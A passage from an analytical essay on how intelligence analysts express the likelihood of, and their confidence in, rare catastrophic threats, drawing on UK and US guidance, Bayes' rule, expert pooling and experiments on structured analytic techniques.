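| 4 | 5–25% | Highly unlikely | High |
| 5 | Above 25% | From "unlikely" to "almost certain" | Very high |

Each step on the logarithmic scale multiplies the likelihood by five. The scale splits "remote chance" into three bands, so a planner can distinguish a 3 percent risk from one of 0.5 or 0.1 percent. The government also applies it to deliberate attacks, for which assessors weigh an attacker's intent and capability against the target's vulnerability and express the result as a percentage. This weakens the official argument for using only words in intelligence assessments, since the same government evidently finds percentages useful for comparing terrorist threats.

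The labels are more confusing than the numbers. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) describes the 5–25 percent likelihood of a catastrophic pandemic as "High". *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the register labels a cyberattack on data centres, in the same band, "highly unlikely". Both labels are defensible, because 5–25 percent is high for a national emergency but low for events in general. But the BCI's *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026), written for business continuity planners, reports that the pandemic has "a high likelihood of occurring", although on the government's figures it probably won't happen within the five-year assessment period.

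The scores also cover different periods, because assessors look two years ahead for malicious risks and five years ahead for the rest. An attack with a 4 percent chance over two years scores 3. If the danger stayed constant, its chance over five years would be nearly 10 percent, which would score 4. A reader who sees the same score for a deliberate release of a virus and a laboratory accident could therefore think them equally likely when the deliberate release is more likely.

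Averaging scores can also understate likelihood. The 2025 register groups some sensitive risks and plots their average score. Suppose one kind of attack has a 0.5 percent chance and scores 2, while another has a 12 percent chance and scores 4. Their average score is 3, which stands for 1–5 percent, but the chance that at least one of them happens is about 12 percent.

The impact scale is too coarse at the top for the worst catastrophes. In the 2025 edition, the bands for deaths also rose fivefold at each step, from 1–8 to 201–1,000, but the highest band covered everything above 1,000. If that pattern had continued, ten million deaths would have scored 10 instead of 5. Assessors also rate a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which leaves out highly unlikely extremes, so they may exclude the worst version of a threat before they score it.

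For an analyst who adopted the idea and extended both scales, fivefold steps would make expected losses easy to compare, because:

log(likelihood × severity) = log(likelihood) + log(severity)

Two threats would have roughly the same expected loss if one scored a point higher for likelihood and a point lower for deaths. Readers would need to be reminded that a threat scoring 4 for likelihood is five times as likely as one scoring 3, not a third more likely. The government explains this in the register but does not report testing whether readers understand it.

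The register is still a better model for catastrophic threats than the British intelligence scale. Of the six risks with the highest impact score in the 2026 guide's chart, four appear to have a likelihood below 5 percent, including a national power failure. On the intelligence scale, all four would be a "remote chance".

### Odds, ranges and comparisons

Writing "1 in 1,000" instead of "0.1 percent" avoids decimal points, which are easy to misplace. An analyst who types 0.01 percent instead of 0.1 percent makes the risk look ten times smaller than it is. A drawback of odds is that a bigger second number means a smaller risk. Keeping the second number the same makes comparison easier, so "100 in 10,000" is easier to compare with "1 in 10,000" than "1 in 100" is. None of the experiments described so far tested odds, so the case for using them rests on preventing decimal errors, without evidence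 that readers understand them better.

Forecasts of rare events are difficult to score, so sceptics have a point when they object that nobody can tell a 1 in 1,000 risk from a 1 in 10,000 one. An analyst who can't tell the difference should give a range that includes both. In the experiments that Collins and Mandel set out to replicate, Jenkins, Harris and Lark found that after an improbable event happened, forecasters who had given either 20 percent or a range of 10 to 30 percent kept more credibility than those who had written "unlikely". Nobody tested a range below 1 percent.

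The upper end of a wide probability range largely determines the expected loss. Suppose 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 seem equally plausible for an event that would kill ten million people. The average probability is 0.505 percent, or about 1 in 200, and the expected loss is 50,500 deaths. If the lower estimate were zero, the expected loss would still be 50,000. An analyst who chose 1 in 1,000 as the midpoint, because it is ten times one figure and a tenth of the other, would report an expected loss of 10,000.

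Extremely small estimates need a further check, because the calculation behind them may be wrong. For example, engineers might put the chance of a laboratory leak at 1 in a million. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that they have made a serious mistake, and the true risk in that case is 1 in 100, the possibility of a mistake adds a risk of 1 in 100,000, ten times the figure they calculated. An analyst should therefore distrust a tiny probability unless the reasoning behind it is reliable enough to support a number that small.

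Readers also need something to compare a small number with. Collins and Mandel cite research by Bilgin and Brenner which found that people interpret a low percentage very differently depending on how common they think the event is. An estimate of 1 percent may alarm a minister who had assumed a threat was impossible but reassure one who had feared 10 percent.

Games of chance provide neutral comparisons. A risk of 1 in 1,000 is about the chance of tossing ten heads in a row. Everyday dangers are more vivid but can mislead. A person in Britain has roughly a 1 in 40,000 chance of dying on the roads in a year. A virus with a 1 in 40,000 yearly chance of killing ten million people has the same likelihood, but the first figure is the chance of one person's death and the second is the chance of ten million deaths at once. A comparison with another large disaster over the same period is safer. The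 following example combines it with odds and a range:

"There is a remote chance, about 1 in 200, that a virus altered or built in a laboratory will kill at least ten million people by 31 December 2031. Plausible estimates run from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. For comparison, the government puts the chance of a catastrophic pandemic over five years at between 1 in 20 and 1 in 4."

A British analyst would need an exception to the rules to keep the numbers, while an American analyst could keep them but would have to explain that 1 in 200 is below the official range for "remote".

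## Stating confidence and disagreement

A minister who reads that the chance of a catastrophe is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 can see that the analysts are unsure, but not why, or whether a few more months of work would narrow the range. Analysts in both countries use a confidence rating to explain this. Michael Morell, a former deputy director of the CIA, thought the worst mistake over Iraq's weapons was that analysts "did not rigorously ask themselves how confident they were", rather than that they reached the wrong conclusion. *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2018) quotes him and argues that agencies still use the word "confidence" for several different things.

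### How British analysts assign a rating

Under the framework the UK government published in March 2025, analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low. They use an evaluation tool with three categories, shown here with an invented example.

| Category | What analysts examine | Engineered virus by 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Information base | The information and sources behind the assessment | One disputed experiment, and little access to company laboratories |
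| Analytical rigour | How they examined that information | Each step to harm estimated separately, with alternatives considered |
| Complexity and volatility | How the subject affects the assessment, including how fast it is changing | Gene-synthesis tools improve every year |

Most analysts would probably rate this "low", because careful reasoning can't make up for missing evidence. The published guidance doesn't explain how the tool weighs the three categories, so a reader can't tell from the rating what the problem is.

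In a supporting statement, the analyst has to identify the specific source of the remaining uncertainty, its effect on the judgement and, where appropriate, how confidence could be increased. "Our confidence is low because we do not know whether anyone has repeated the experiment" would be a good start, since a minister could pay for someone to repeat it. Writing only that "information is limited" would not meet this standard, because it does not identify what information is missing.

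Friedman and Zeckhauser propose splitting confidence into three parts: how reliable the evidence is, how much reasonable people disagree, and how much new information could change the estimate. They asked 1,000 people recruited online to make political forecasts and rate each one on all three, using five-point scales. Participants gave all three the same rating only 17 percent of the time, and for a quarter of the forecasts the ratings differed by at least three points.

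The British categories do not record disagreement separately, whereas the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change asks its authors to rate both the evidence and how much experts agree. A British analyst can still describe a disagreement in the supporting statement, and for a new technology that description will often be the most useful part of the statement.

### American levels without definitions

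In Directive 203, ODNI tells American analysts what confidence can be based on, such as logic, the quantity and quality of sources, and understanding of the topic, but does not define high, moderate or low confidence. Analysts must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, so "We judge with moderate confidence that an attack is very unlikely" has to become two sentences.

The rule was a response to senior readers' frustration with confusing statements of confidence, according to a 2019 National Intelligence University paper that ODNI (2024) released under freedom of information law. In 2013 Robert Cardillo, a deputy director of national intelligence, ordered separate statements in the President's Daily Brief and the National Intelligence Council's work. ODNI put the rule into Directive 203 two years later.

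According to the university's paper, confusion persisted because agencies still used different criteria. All gave the most weight to source quality, but some also considered the number and nature of the assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the risk of deception. Analysts also seemed to choose "moderate" by default for most reports, so that rating gave readers little information. The paper set out four options for colleagues to comment on: improving the guidance, rebuilding the concept, replacing it or leaving it unchanged.

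An example in the paper shows how hard it is to separate likelihood from confidence. The paper treats "Sylvania probably will invade Freedonia tomorrow", held with moderate confidence, as plausible, but calls "Sylvania almost certainly will invade", held with low confidence, nonsensical.

In 2007 CIA director Michael Hayden briefed George W. Bush on a suspected nuclear reactor at al-Kibar in Syria. Hayden had little doubt that it belonged to a weapons programme, but his analysts could not find the other parts of one, such as a plant for reprocessing fuel, so he presented that judgement with low confidence. Bush replied that this made a strike very hard to justify, and he did not order one. Israel bombed the site later that year. The president needed to know both that Hayden's belief was strong and that it rested on inference.

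### High confidence in what?

In January 2017 the CIA, the FBI and the National Security Agency published a joint assessment that Vladimir Putin had ordered a campaign to influence the 2016 American election. The introductory note, ODNI's *Background to “Assessing Russian Activities and Intentions in Recent US Elections”* (2017), explains that judgements often include both a likelihood and a confidence level. But for their central judgements the agencies wrote only "We have high confidence in these judgments", without giving a likelihood. That could mean the judgements were almost certainly true, or that they were probably true and based on good evidence.

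The agencies also differed in how confident they were that Putin had aspired to help Donald Trump's chances when possible. All three made this judgement, the CIA and FBI with high confidence and the NSA with moderate confidence. The public version didn't explain the difference, so readers couldn't tell whether the NSA thought the judgement less likely to be true or just less well supported.

The CIA's *Tradecraft Review of the 2016 Intelligence Community Assessment on Russian Election Interference* (2025) gave some of the reasons eight years later. The NSA had cited the limited sources, the lack of corroboration and "the possibility for an alternative judgment". The first two are about evidence, but the third is at least partly about likelihood, because a plausible rival explanation makes the favoured one less probable. The CIA's main drafters had less than a week to write, and the finished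 assessment did not describe any alternative.

The reviewers concluded that the judgement merited only moderate confidence. The agencies' definition of high confidence called for high-quality information from multiple sources, and the assessment emphasised a single secret report. Friedman and Zeckhauser object to counting sources, since one decisive source can be enough. But this report was hardly decisive, as a senior CIA officer said of one key clause that "five people read it five ways". The reviewers still thought that the assessment used the reading closest to the raw intelligence.

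The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election* had been more favorable, finding the differing confidence levels justified and properly presented, and reporting that those who disagreed had been able to say so.

The CIA's reviewers still called the overall assessment "defensible". But The Japan Times reported that when John Ratcliffe, the CIA's director, released the review, he wrote that Obama-era officials had "manipulated intelligence" and did not mention that the review backed the original conclusion. Analysts who lower a confidence level are commenting on the evidence, but a reader who has never seen the levels defined can easily mistake the change for a retraction.

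### When low confidence sounds reassuring

Suppose an analyst writes, "There is a remote chance that an engineered virus will kill ten million people by 2035. We have low confidence in this judgement." The wording complies with Directive 203, but a busy minister may relax because the threat sounds improbable and the evidence for it sounds thin.

That reading gets the second sentence backwards. The analyst has low confidence in the estimate, so the true risk could be quite different, and when the estimate is near zero, the risk can be much higher but only slightly lower. An estimate of 1 percent can be at most one percentage point too high, but it could be 10 or 20 points too low. Similarly, a doctor may tell a patient before any tests that she is very unlikely to have a rare disease, simply because few people have it. That estimate is reasonable, but it isn't a good reason to skip the tests.

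A calculation set out by Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, allows for the chance that the argument behind an estimate is wrong. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the argument is sound, then:

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

Suppose the analyst's argument gives a 1 percent chance of the pandemic, and the analyst is 80 percent sure that the argument is sound. If it isn't, the chance is 10 percent:

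(0.01 × 0.8) + (0.10 × 0.2) = 0.028

The analyst should report about 3 percent rather than 1 percent with a warning, because a likelihood should include any doubts the analyst can quantify. The confidence rating is still useful, since one new finding could move the estimate to 1 or 10 percent.

None of the experiments described here tested how readers interpret "remote" beside "low confidence", so the danger of double reassurance is plausible but unproven. Friedman and Zeckhauser tested how officials respond to weak evidence by giving 223 national security professionals at the US National War College three scenarios: a hostage rescue, a drone strike and limits on air travel after a reported terrorist plot. Officials tended to support action more when analysts had a lot of reliable evidence than when they had little, although the difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical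 significance.

Demanding good evidence before a drone strike is prudent, because a mistake could kill innocent people. The same instinct is less prudent when the proposed action is to stockpile vaccines. The analyst can make the danger of waiting clearer by stating which way the estimate could be wrong, and why:

"There is a remote chance, about 3 percent, that an engineered virus will kill at least ten million people by the end of 2035. We have low confidence in this estimate, and the true risk could be much higher. The estimate depends on a disputed experiment, which suggests that a small group could make such a virus. The chance is about 10 percent if the experiment is right and about 1 percent if it is wrong. Repeating the experiment would take six months."

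Analysts should also avoid using words like "confident" or "certain" for the likelihood itself. The European Food Safety Authority considered expressing probabilities as "% certainty", but its *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* points out that "5% certain" sounds like weak knowledge when it means 95 percent certainty that the event won't happen. The authority's solution is to state the certainty of the more likely outcome. That works for food safety, but a warning that began "We are 97 percent certain that there will be no pandemic" would draw attention away from the 3 percent chance that prompted it.

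### Combining estimates that disagree

Much of the uncertainty about a new technology comes from disagreement among experts who have seen the same evidence. Suppose three specialists put the chance of the pandemic at 0.1, 1 and 20 percent. An analyst who wants a single figure could take the mean, the median (the middle estimate) or the geometric mean, which for three estimates is the cube root of their product.

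| Pooling rule | Result | Expected deaths | American term | British term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 7.0% | 703,000 | Very unlikely | Falls between "remote chance" and "highly unlikely" |
| Median | 1% | 100,000 | Remote | Remote chance |
| Geometric mean | 1.3% | 126,000 | Remote | Remote chance |

An American analyst can change the official probability term and raise the expected loss sevenfold by combining probability estimates with the mean instead of the median. Neither Directive 203 nor the British guidance on uncertainty prescribes a rule for combining estimates.

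The mean is the right choice if the analyst thinks each specialist is equally likely to have the correct figure. But about 95 percent of it comes from the highest estimate, and if the specialist who gave that estimate had said 60 percent, the mean would have been 20 percent. The median would not have changed, so one eccentric expert can't distort it, but it also wouldn't reflect the estimate of an expert who had noticed something the others missed.

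The geometric mean suits experts who are guessing at orders of magnitude, when an estimate is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. Its weakness is that very low estimates affect it heavily. If the most sceptical specialist had said 0.001 percent instead of 0.1, the geometric mean would have fallen from 1.3 to 0.3 percent, while the arithmetic mean would hardly have changed. A single estimate of zero would have made the geometric mean zero, regardless of the other estimates.

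An analyst should choose the rule for combining estimates before seeing them, because anyone who chooses afterwards can pick the rule that gives the answer they prefer. For a severe threat, the mean is usually the safest basis for calculating expected loss, provided the analyst has checked whether the highest estimate deserves equal weight.

### Pooled figures, ranges and dissents

A pooled figure lets a minister compare the pandemic with other threats and stops officials from quoting only the expert who suits them. But "7 percent" looks like a shared view, even though none of the three specialists believes it.

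A range of 0.1 to 20 percent shows how much the experts disagree, but not where most of their estimates fall. Readers may also mistake it for one analyst's uncertainty. Mandel and Irwin suggest in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* that a range could stand for the analyst's credible interval, the span the analyst thinks probably contains the right figure. The range of three experts' best guesses is not such an interval, because the right figure could easily lie outside it. The analyst should therefore label the range "the lowest and highest of three expert estimates".

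Naming the dissenters and giving their reasons takes more space, but it lets policymakers question why analysts disagree. During the search for Osama bin Laden, the head of the CIA's bin Laden team saw a 95 percent chance that he was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. Michael Morell, the CIA's deputy director, put it at 60 percent. President Obama asked why they differed. Morell explained that the counterterrorism officials trusted their methods after a run of successes, while the intelligence failure over Iraq had made him wary of circumstantial evidence. Averaging the two estimates to 77.5 percent would have hidden this difference.

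Directive 203 requires agencies to tell readers about significant differences in judgement, but readers can disregard them. In the 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons, State Department analysts disputed the claim that Iraq's purchase of aluminium tubes showed an intention to build uranium centrifuges. The invasion went ahead, and scholars still disagree about how much weight the dissent deserved.

Disagreement can also encourage officials to wait. In Friedman and Zeckhauser's experiment, some officials read that the analysts largely agreed, while others read that the analysts disagreed significantly. The table shows each group's average support for gathering more information before deciding, on a seven-point scale.

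| What further study could do | Analysts largely agree | Analysts disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Could change the estimate substantially | 5.19 | 5.32 |
| Would not change it substantially | 4.31 | 5.01 |

Officials wanted to wait when further study could change the estimate, whether or not the analysts agreed. Disagreement made them noticeably more inclined to wait even when further study would not change the estimate. Friedman and Zeckhauser regard this as sensible, and it may be before a raid. But specialists could disagree about an engineered pandemic for decades, and a minister who waits for them to agree may lose the time needed to build vaccine factories.

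An analyst can reduce that risk by giving the pooled figure, the individual estimates and the reason for the gap together, then stating whether delay would help:

"Three specialists put the chance at 0.1, 1 and 20 percent, an average of 7 percent. The highest estimate comes from the only specialist who has worked with the new synthesis machines, and she thinks a small group could use them. The other two think the work still needs a large laboratory. We do not expect further study to settle this before the decision on the vaccine factory is due."

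## Using scenarios and warning indicators for unlikely events

When further study can't settle an estimate in time, policymakers can still ask what to watch for. ODNI's Directive 203 requires American analysts to identify indicators whenever they describe an alternative to their main judgement. An indicator is an observable sign, chosen in advance, that would raise or lower the estimated likelihood of an event.

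For most threats, analysts can find warning indicators by studying earlier cases. For an event that has never happened, such as someone killing a million people with an engineered virus, they have to imagine a case and ask what an observer would have seen. The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer*, published in 2009, describes two ways to do this: high-impact/low-probability analysis and "what if?" analysis. Both are structured analytic techniques, which are set procedures that make analysts state their assumptions and consider alternatives.

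### Working forwards from today

High-impact/low-probability analysis is for events that analysts and policymakers consider so unlikely that they have given little thought to the consequences. The CIA cites the fall of the Shah of Iran, the reunification of Germany and the collapse of the Soviet Union as events that seemed improbable until they happened. Analysts accept that the event would matter enough to study and don't have to show first that it is likely. They then work through the following steps.

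| Step | Applied to an engineered virus |
|---|---|
| Define the outcome and why it matters | By the end of 2035, a virus altered or built in a laboratory kills at least a million people |
| Describe the plausible pathways | An extremist group builds and releases it, or a government laboratory leaks it |
| Add triggers that could start or speed up a pathway | A government collapses and its weapons scientists look for work |
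| List indicators for each pathway | The group tries to recruit virologists, or laboratory staff fall ill without explanation |
| Identify what could prevent the outcome | Suppliers screen orders for synthetic DNA, or inspectors close unsafe laboratories |

Triggers matter because analysts who only extend present trends will miss sudden changes. The CIA suggests asking colleagues with varied experience to propose triggers. A virologist may know how a virus could escape from a laboratory but not think about what unpaid scientists might do after a coup.

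The last step shows policymakers which measures would block each pathway. For example, screening DNA orders would hinder the extremist group but would not prevent a leak from a government laboratory.

### Working backwards from the disaster

"What if?" analysis assumes the event has already happened. It suits a team that is firmly convinced the event won't happen. The analysts concentrate on explaining how it came about and spend less time on its consequences.

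Analysts can identify warning indicators for an unlikely event by imagining that it has happened and working backwards. Suppose it is March 2035 and a virus has killed a million people. For it to have spread this far, doctors in the first city must have failed to recognise it for weeks. Before that, someone must have released it, and to do so they must have had a working sample, a place to keep it, skilled people and money. At each stage, the analysts ask what must have been true and what traces it would have left, such as a lease, a rejected order or a scientist who left a job without explanation. They use these traces as indicators and check for them regularly.

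Huber (2025), writing for the US Army War College, applies the method to an attack with carfentanil, an extremely potent synthetic opioid. He argues that the method reduces bias by directing attention to the indicators and variables that lead up to the event rather than to its consequences. This is useful for a catastrophe, where discussion can easily focus on the number of deaths.

Analysts using either technique stop debating how likely the event is for a while, so they still have to estimate its probability separately, for instance by multiplying the chances of each step. But if working backwards from the event reveals a pathway they had missed, they should raise their estimate.

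Two other exercises test the analysts' work. In a premortem, which the psychologist Gary Klein developed for planning projects, team members imagine that their assessment proved badly wrong, and each writes down reasons before anyone speaks. This lets junior analysts raise doubts without seeming disloyal. A red team plays the adversary. For the virus, outside biologists and former police officers might look for ways around the safeguards that the assessment relies on.

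The red team should come from outside the office because appointing a colleague to disagree may not work. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a RAND Corporation study by Artner, Girven and Bruce, cites research on devil's advocates, people whose job is to argue against the group. These advocates did not necessarily make the group reconsider its assumptions and sometimes left it more confident in its preferred answer.

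### Choosing indicators

Analysts often choose indicators that would give them little information. In *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) asked British intelligence analysts to list indicators to watch for in the future, as part of a larger exercise. Eighteen analysts listed 68 indicators in total. Of these, 22 could have confirmed the analyst's conclusion, 19 could have contradicted it, and 27 could have done either, depending on the circumstances.

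A useful indicator is observable, specific to one pathway and available early enough to act on. It also has a threshold and a named owner. The examples below concern an extremist group that tries to build a virus.

| Weak version | Problem | Better version |
|---|---|---|
| The group becomes more interested in biology | Nobody can observe it directly | The group approaches trained virologists |
| Sales of laboratory equipment rise | Hospitals and universities also buy equipment | A buyer linked to the group orders DNA that a supplier's screening software flags |
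| Hospitals report an unknown disease | The release has already happened | A member of the group seeks work in a high-security laboratory |
| Suppliers refuse more orders | Nobody knows how many are too many | Suppliers refuse three orders from linked buyers within a year |
| The government will monitor refused orders | No one in particular has to look | The head of the biosecurity team reviews refused orders every month |

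How early an indicator must appear depends on the response. A sign that appears six months before an attack is too late to start a vaccine factory that takes three years to build, but it would still leave time to find the group planning it or buy masks. Reports of an unknown disease come too late to prevent the attack, but they could save many lives by starting the medical response sooner. An analyst should therefore list each indicator beside the decisions it could still affect.

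When an indicator crosses its threshold, the analyst should have to reconsider the estimate and tell the policymaker the result. Crossing it shouldn't commit the government to a policy, because the analyst would then be making the decision. Ministers can, however, agree in advance what they would do if the estimate passed 10 percent, since they have more time to think before a crisis than during one.

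### How far one sign should move the estimate

Suppose analysts estimate a 1 percent chance that an extremist group is trying to build a deadly virus. They learn that the group has ordered DNA that a supplier's software flagged as dangerous. They estimate that half of groups trying to build a virus would place such an order, and that 5 percent of other groups would too, perhaps because a member is a biology student or the software makes mistakes. Such an order is therefore ten times more likely if the group is trying to build a virus.

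Bayes' rule shows how much the new evidence should change the estimate. If *T* means that the threat is real and *S* is the sign:

P(*T* | *S*) = P(*S* | *T*) × P(*T*) / [P(*S* | *T*) × P(*T*) + P(*S* | not *T*) × P(not *T*)]

= (0.5 × 0.01) / (0.5 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 0.09

Of 10,000 such groups, 100 are building a virus, and 50 of those place a flagged order. Of the 9,900 groups not building one, 495 also place a flagged order. So only 50 of the 545 groups with flagged orders, or about 9 percent, are building a virus.

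If the probability that a group poses a threat rises from 1 to 9 percent, the group is still probably innocent, but the expected loss is nine times as large if nothing else changes. An official who hears only that the evidence is "ten times likelier if the threat is real" may wrongly assume that the group is almost certainly guilty. Another who hears only that the group is probably innocent may wrongly drop the matter. ODNI requires analysts to explain how new information changed a major judgement, and this calculation provides most of the explanation.

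| What the analysts learn | Chance that the group is building a virus |
|---|---|
| Nothing new | 1% |
| It placed a flagged order | 9% |
| It placed no flagged order, and they would have known if it had | 0.5% |
| It placed a flagged order, and they find a second, independent sign of equal strength | 50% |

Two signs have this much effect only if they are independent. A report from another agency about the same order adds nothing. In an experiment in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020), people using a structured technique tended to treat two perfectly correlated pieces of evidence as separate, and did so even more when the researchers made the overlap more obvious.

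The result also depends on how much more likely the sign is if the threat is real. If it is three times more likely, the estimate rises to only 3 percent, and if it is thirty times more likely, to 23 percent. Analysts can often measure part of this ratio, because suppliers know how many flagged orders turn out to be innocent. They have much less evidence about how often real plotters place such orders. It is therefore better to report a range and say which figure is a guess.

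Analysts can learn this kind of reasoning quickly. Karvetski and Mandel report a study in which intelligence analysts judged the probabilities of two competing explanations and then chose between them. Only 53 percent consistently chose the explanation they had rated more probable. After brief training with diagrams that sorted cases into whole-number groups, as in the example of the 10,000 groups, 83 percent did.

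### What tests of structured techniques have found

Researchers have tested analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), a structured technique, much more than the two techniques designed for unlikely events. Richards Heuer, a CIA analyst, created ACH to stop colleagues from looking only for evidence that supported their favourite explanation. Analysts list the hypotheses across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, and rate how well each item fits each hypothesis. They then favour the hypothesis with the least evidence against it, regardless of how much evidence supports it.

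Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) has the advantage of making analysts give an unlikely catastrophe its own column in the matrix, but it has no step for base rates. A flagged DNA order fits the hypothesis that a group is building a virus and counts against the hypothesis that the order is harmless. On that evidence alone, ACH would rank the virus hypothesis first, although Bayes' rule, which accounts for the base rate, gives it a probability of only 9 percent.

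Dhami and colleagues tested the technique on fifty British analysts. They randomly assigned half of them to use it after half a day's training. Each analyst had to work out which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to, using the size of each tribe and twelve facts about him. The right answer was a tribe that made up 30 percent of the population, and the probability that he belonged to it was 46 percent.

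| Result | Trained in ACH | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the right tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Used the sizes of the tribes | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Considered which evidence was most informative | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Checked whether different assumptions would change the answer | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |

The technique did not make analysts more accurate, and those who used it were much more likely to ignore base rates, which is a serious fault when the threat is rare. Only five of the trained analysts followed its central rule of counting just the evidence against each hypothesis. But far more of them checked how much their answer depended on their assumptions, which a policymaker facing a disputed threat needs to know.

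Karvetski and Mandel tested ACH with vaguer evidence because defenders can object that real intelligence does not come as twelve reliable percentages. They gave 227 Canadian graduates six invented criminal cases that included words such as "likely" and statements from informants of varying reliability. Participants who used ACH reasoned no more consistently than those who used no technique. However, the participants were not analysts, and the study could not measure accuracy because the cases had no correct answers.

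Earlier results were mixed. Artner and colleagues describe a 2000 study in which structured hypothesis testing made military analysts much more accurate in one experiment but had little effect in another. In a 2004 experiment, analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) reduced bias only among people with no professional intelligence background.

None of these experiments tested high-impact/low-probability or "what if?" analysis. The closest evidence is a pilot review by Artner and colleagues of a small number of American intelligence publications. The publications that used structured techniques generally covered a wider range of possible outcomes and implications than those that didn't. An agency would want that range in a warning about an unlikely event, but the techniques may not have produced it, since analysts may have used them more often for broad questions.

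*Teaching Structured Analytic Techniques across Nations* (2025) also defends the techniques, arguing that research often overlooks how differently countries and agencies teach them and so gives a distorted picture of how well they work. A study that offers half a day of training is a weak test of a skill that may take months to learn. But agencies could find out how well the techniques work by testing their own courses, and when Artner and colleagues interviewed officials in 2014, they found no agency that routinely measured the techniques' effect on its analysis.

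Many of the analysts interviewed also said that the techniques took too long, especially for reports with short deadlines. This objection is weaker for a threat that may take ten years to develop. Given the evidence, an agency can reasonably use scenarios to find pathways and indicators, but it has no grounds for claiming that the scenarios make its probability estimates more accurate.

### Vivid stories and outdated lists

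Scenarios may worsen probability estimates. Artner and colleagues cite two experiments by the psychologist Philip Tetlock in which developing scenarios made people's predictions less accurate. Someone who reads a convincing account of an attack may judge the attack more likely without judging any other outcome less likely.

Heuer and his co-author Randolph Pherson reply that intelligence agencies use scenarios to outline several possible futures, as in *Global Trends*, not to predict which one will happen. That is a fair description of their purpose, but a minister who reads three pages about dying patients will still form an impression of how likely the attack is.

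Extra detail also makes a story more persuasive while making it less probable. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked 115 people at a forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts, to estimate the chance of events in the following year. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations. Others estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that this suspension would follow. The typical estimate was 0.14 percent for the suspension alone and 0.47 percent for both events, although two events together can never be more likely than either one alone.

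The same mistake could easily affect a warning about an engineered virus. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance that an extremist group will kill a million people with one, and a 20 percent chance that the group responsible would be led by a former vaccine researcher. Adding the researcher gives the story a villain and a motive, but lowers its probability to 0.4 percent.

Analysts can't simply leave out the details, because they need them to find indicators. A scenario about "a group with expertise" gives the police nothing to look for, while one about a former vaccine researcher suggests whom to ask about. The analysts can keep most of that detail in their working papers and write down the probability of the whole event before they begin the story. If the figure rises afterwards, they should be able to name the new evidence or pathway that justifies the change. A scenario that does reach a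 policymaker should come with a warning:

"We put the chance of this event at about 2 percent. The scenario below is one of several ways it could happen, and is much less likely than the event as a whole."

Indicators can also become outdated without anyone noticing. A group that owns a machine for making DNA doesn't need to order it from a supplier, so the absence of flagged orders would not be evidence about whether the group was building a virus. An analyst still using the old list of indicators would cut the estimate in half anyway. A plotter who learns what the authorities are watching can mislead analysts in the same way by avoiding it.

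An expiry date on each indicator would force its owner to replace or renew it. Forecasting questions can also help because they have deadlines. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* describes how to combine scenario planning with probabilistic forecasting by breaking a broad issue into specific questions. *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) likewise proposes supplementing scenarios, red teams and other established methods with forecasts.

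For example, if the forecast probability that a company will sell a desktop DNA machine by the end of 2028 rose from 20 to 70 percent, analysts would know to look for a replacement for the flagged-order indicator before the machine went on sale.

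## Presenting a catastrophic risk without numbing or alarming the reader

A minister can receive a sound probability, an honest confidence rating and a good list of indicators, and still dismiss the threat or panic about it. In *Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence*, Friedman and Zeckhauser (2012) call the first error consequence neglect, which means focusing too much on an outcome's likelihood and too little on the harm it would do, as when an official rounds a 2 percent risk down to zero. The second, probability neglect, is the reverse, and can lead to a crash programme against something that will probably never happen.

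### How estimates encourage consequence neglect

Analysts can neglect consequences before the minister does. Friedman and Zeckhauser partly blame the habit of judging analysts by their "batting average", the share of their predictions that come true. Suppose an analyst in early 2012 sees a 60 percent chance that Bashar al-Assad will still rule Syria at the end of the year. If she simply predicts that he will, she can expect 0.6 points. If she states both probabilities and earns whichever one she gave to the actual outcome, she can expect less:

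(0.6 × 0.6) + (0.4 × 0.4) = 0.52

If an analyst's score is the probability she gave to what actually happened, she gains by leaving out the less likely outcome. For a catastrophe with a 2 percent chance, she would expect 0.98 points for giving it no probability and 0.96 for reporting the 2 percent. Proper scoring rules, such as the Brier score, remove this incentive.

Of the 379 American estimates that Friedman and Zeckhauser searched, 53 percent examined a single possibility and only 4 percent gave a probability as a number. Layout can also make an alternative seem unimportant. The 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons opened with 42 paragraphs supporting its main judgement, followed by a two-paragraph box of doubts. An unlikely catastrophe described in a box like that would look like an afterthought.

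### Fear and probability neglect

The psychologists Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people what they would pay to avoid either a chance of losing $20 or a chance of a painful but harmless electric shock. Sunstein reports the following median answers in *Probability Neglect* (2002).

| Chance | To avoid losing $20 | To avoid the shock |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1 | $7 |
| 99% | $18 | $10 |

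People's payments roughly followed the odds for the money, but making the shock 99 times as likely raised the typical payment by less than half.

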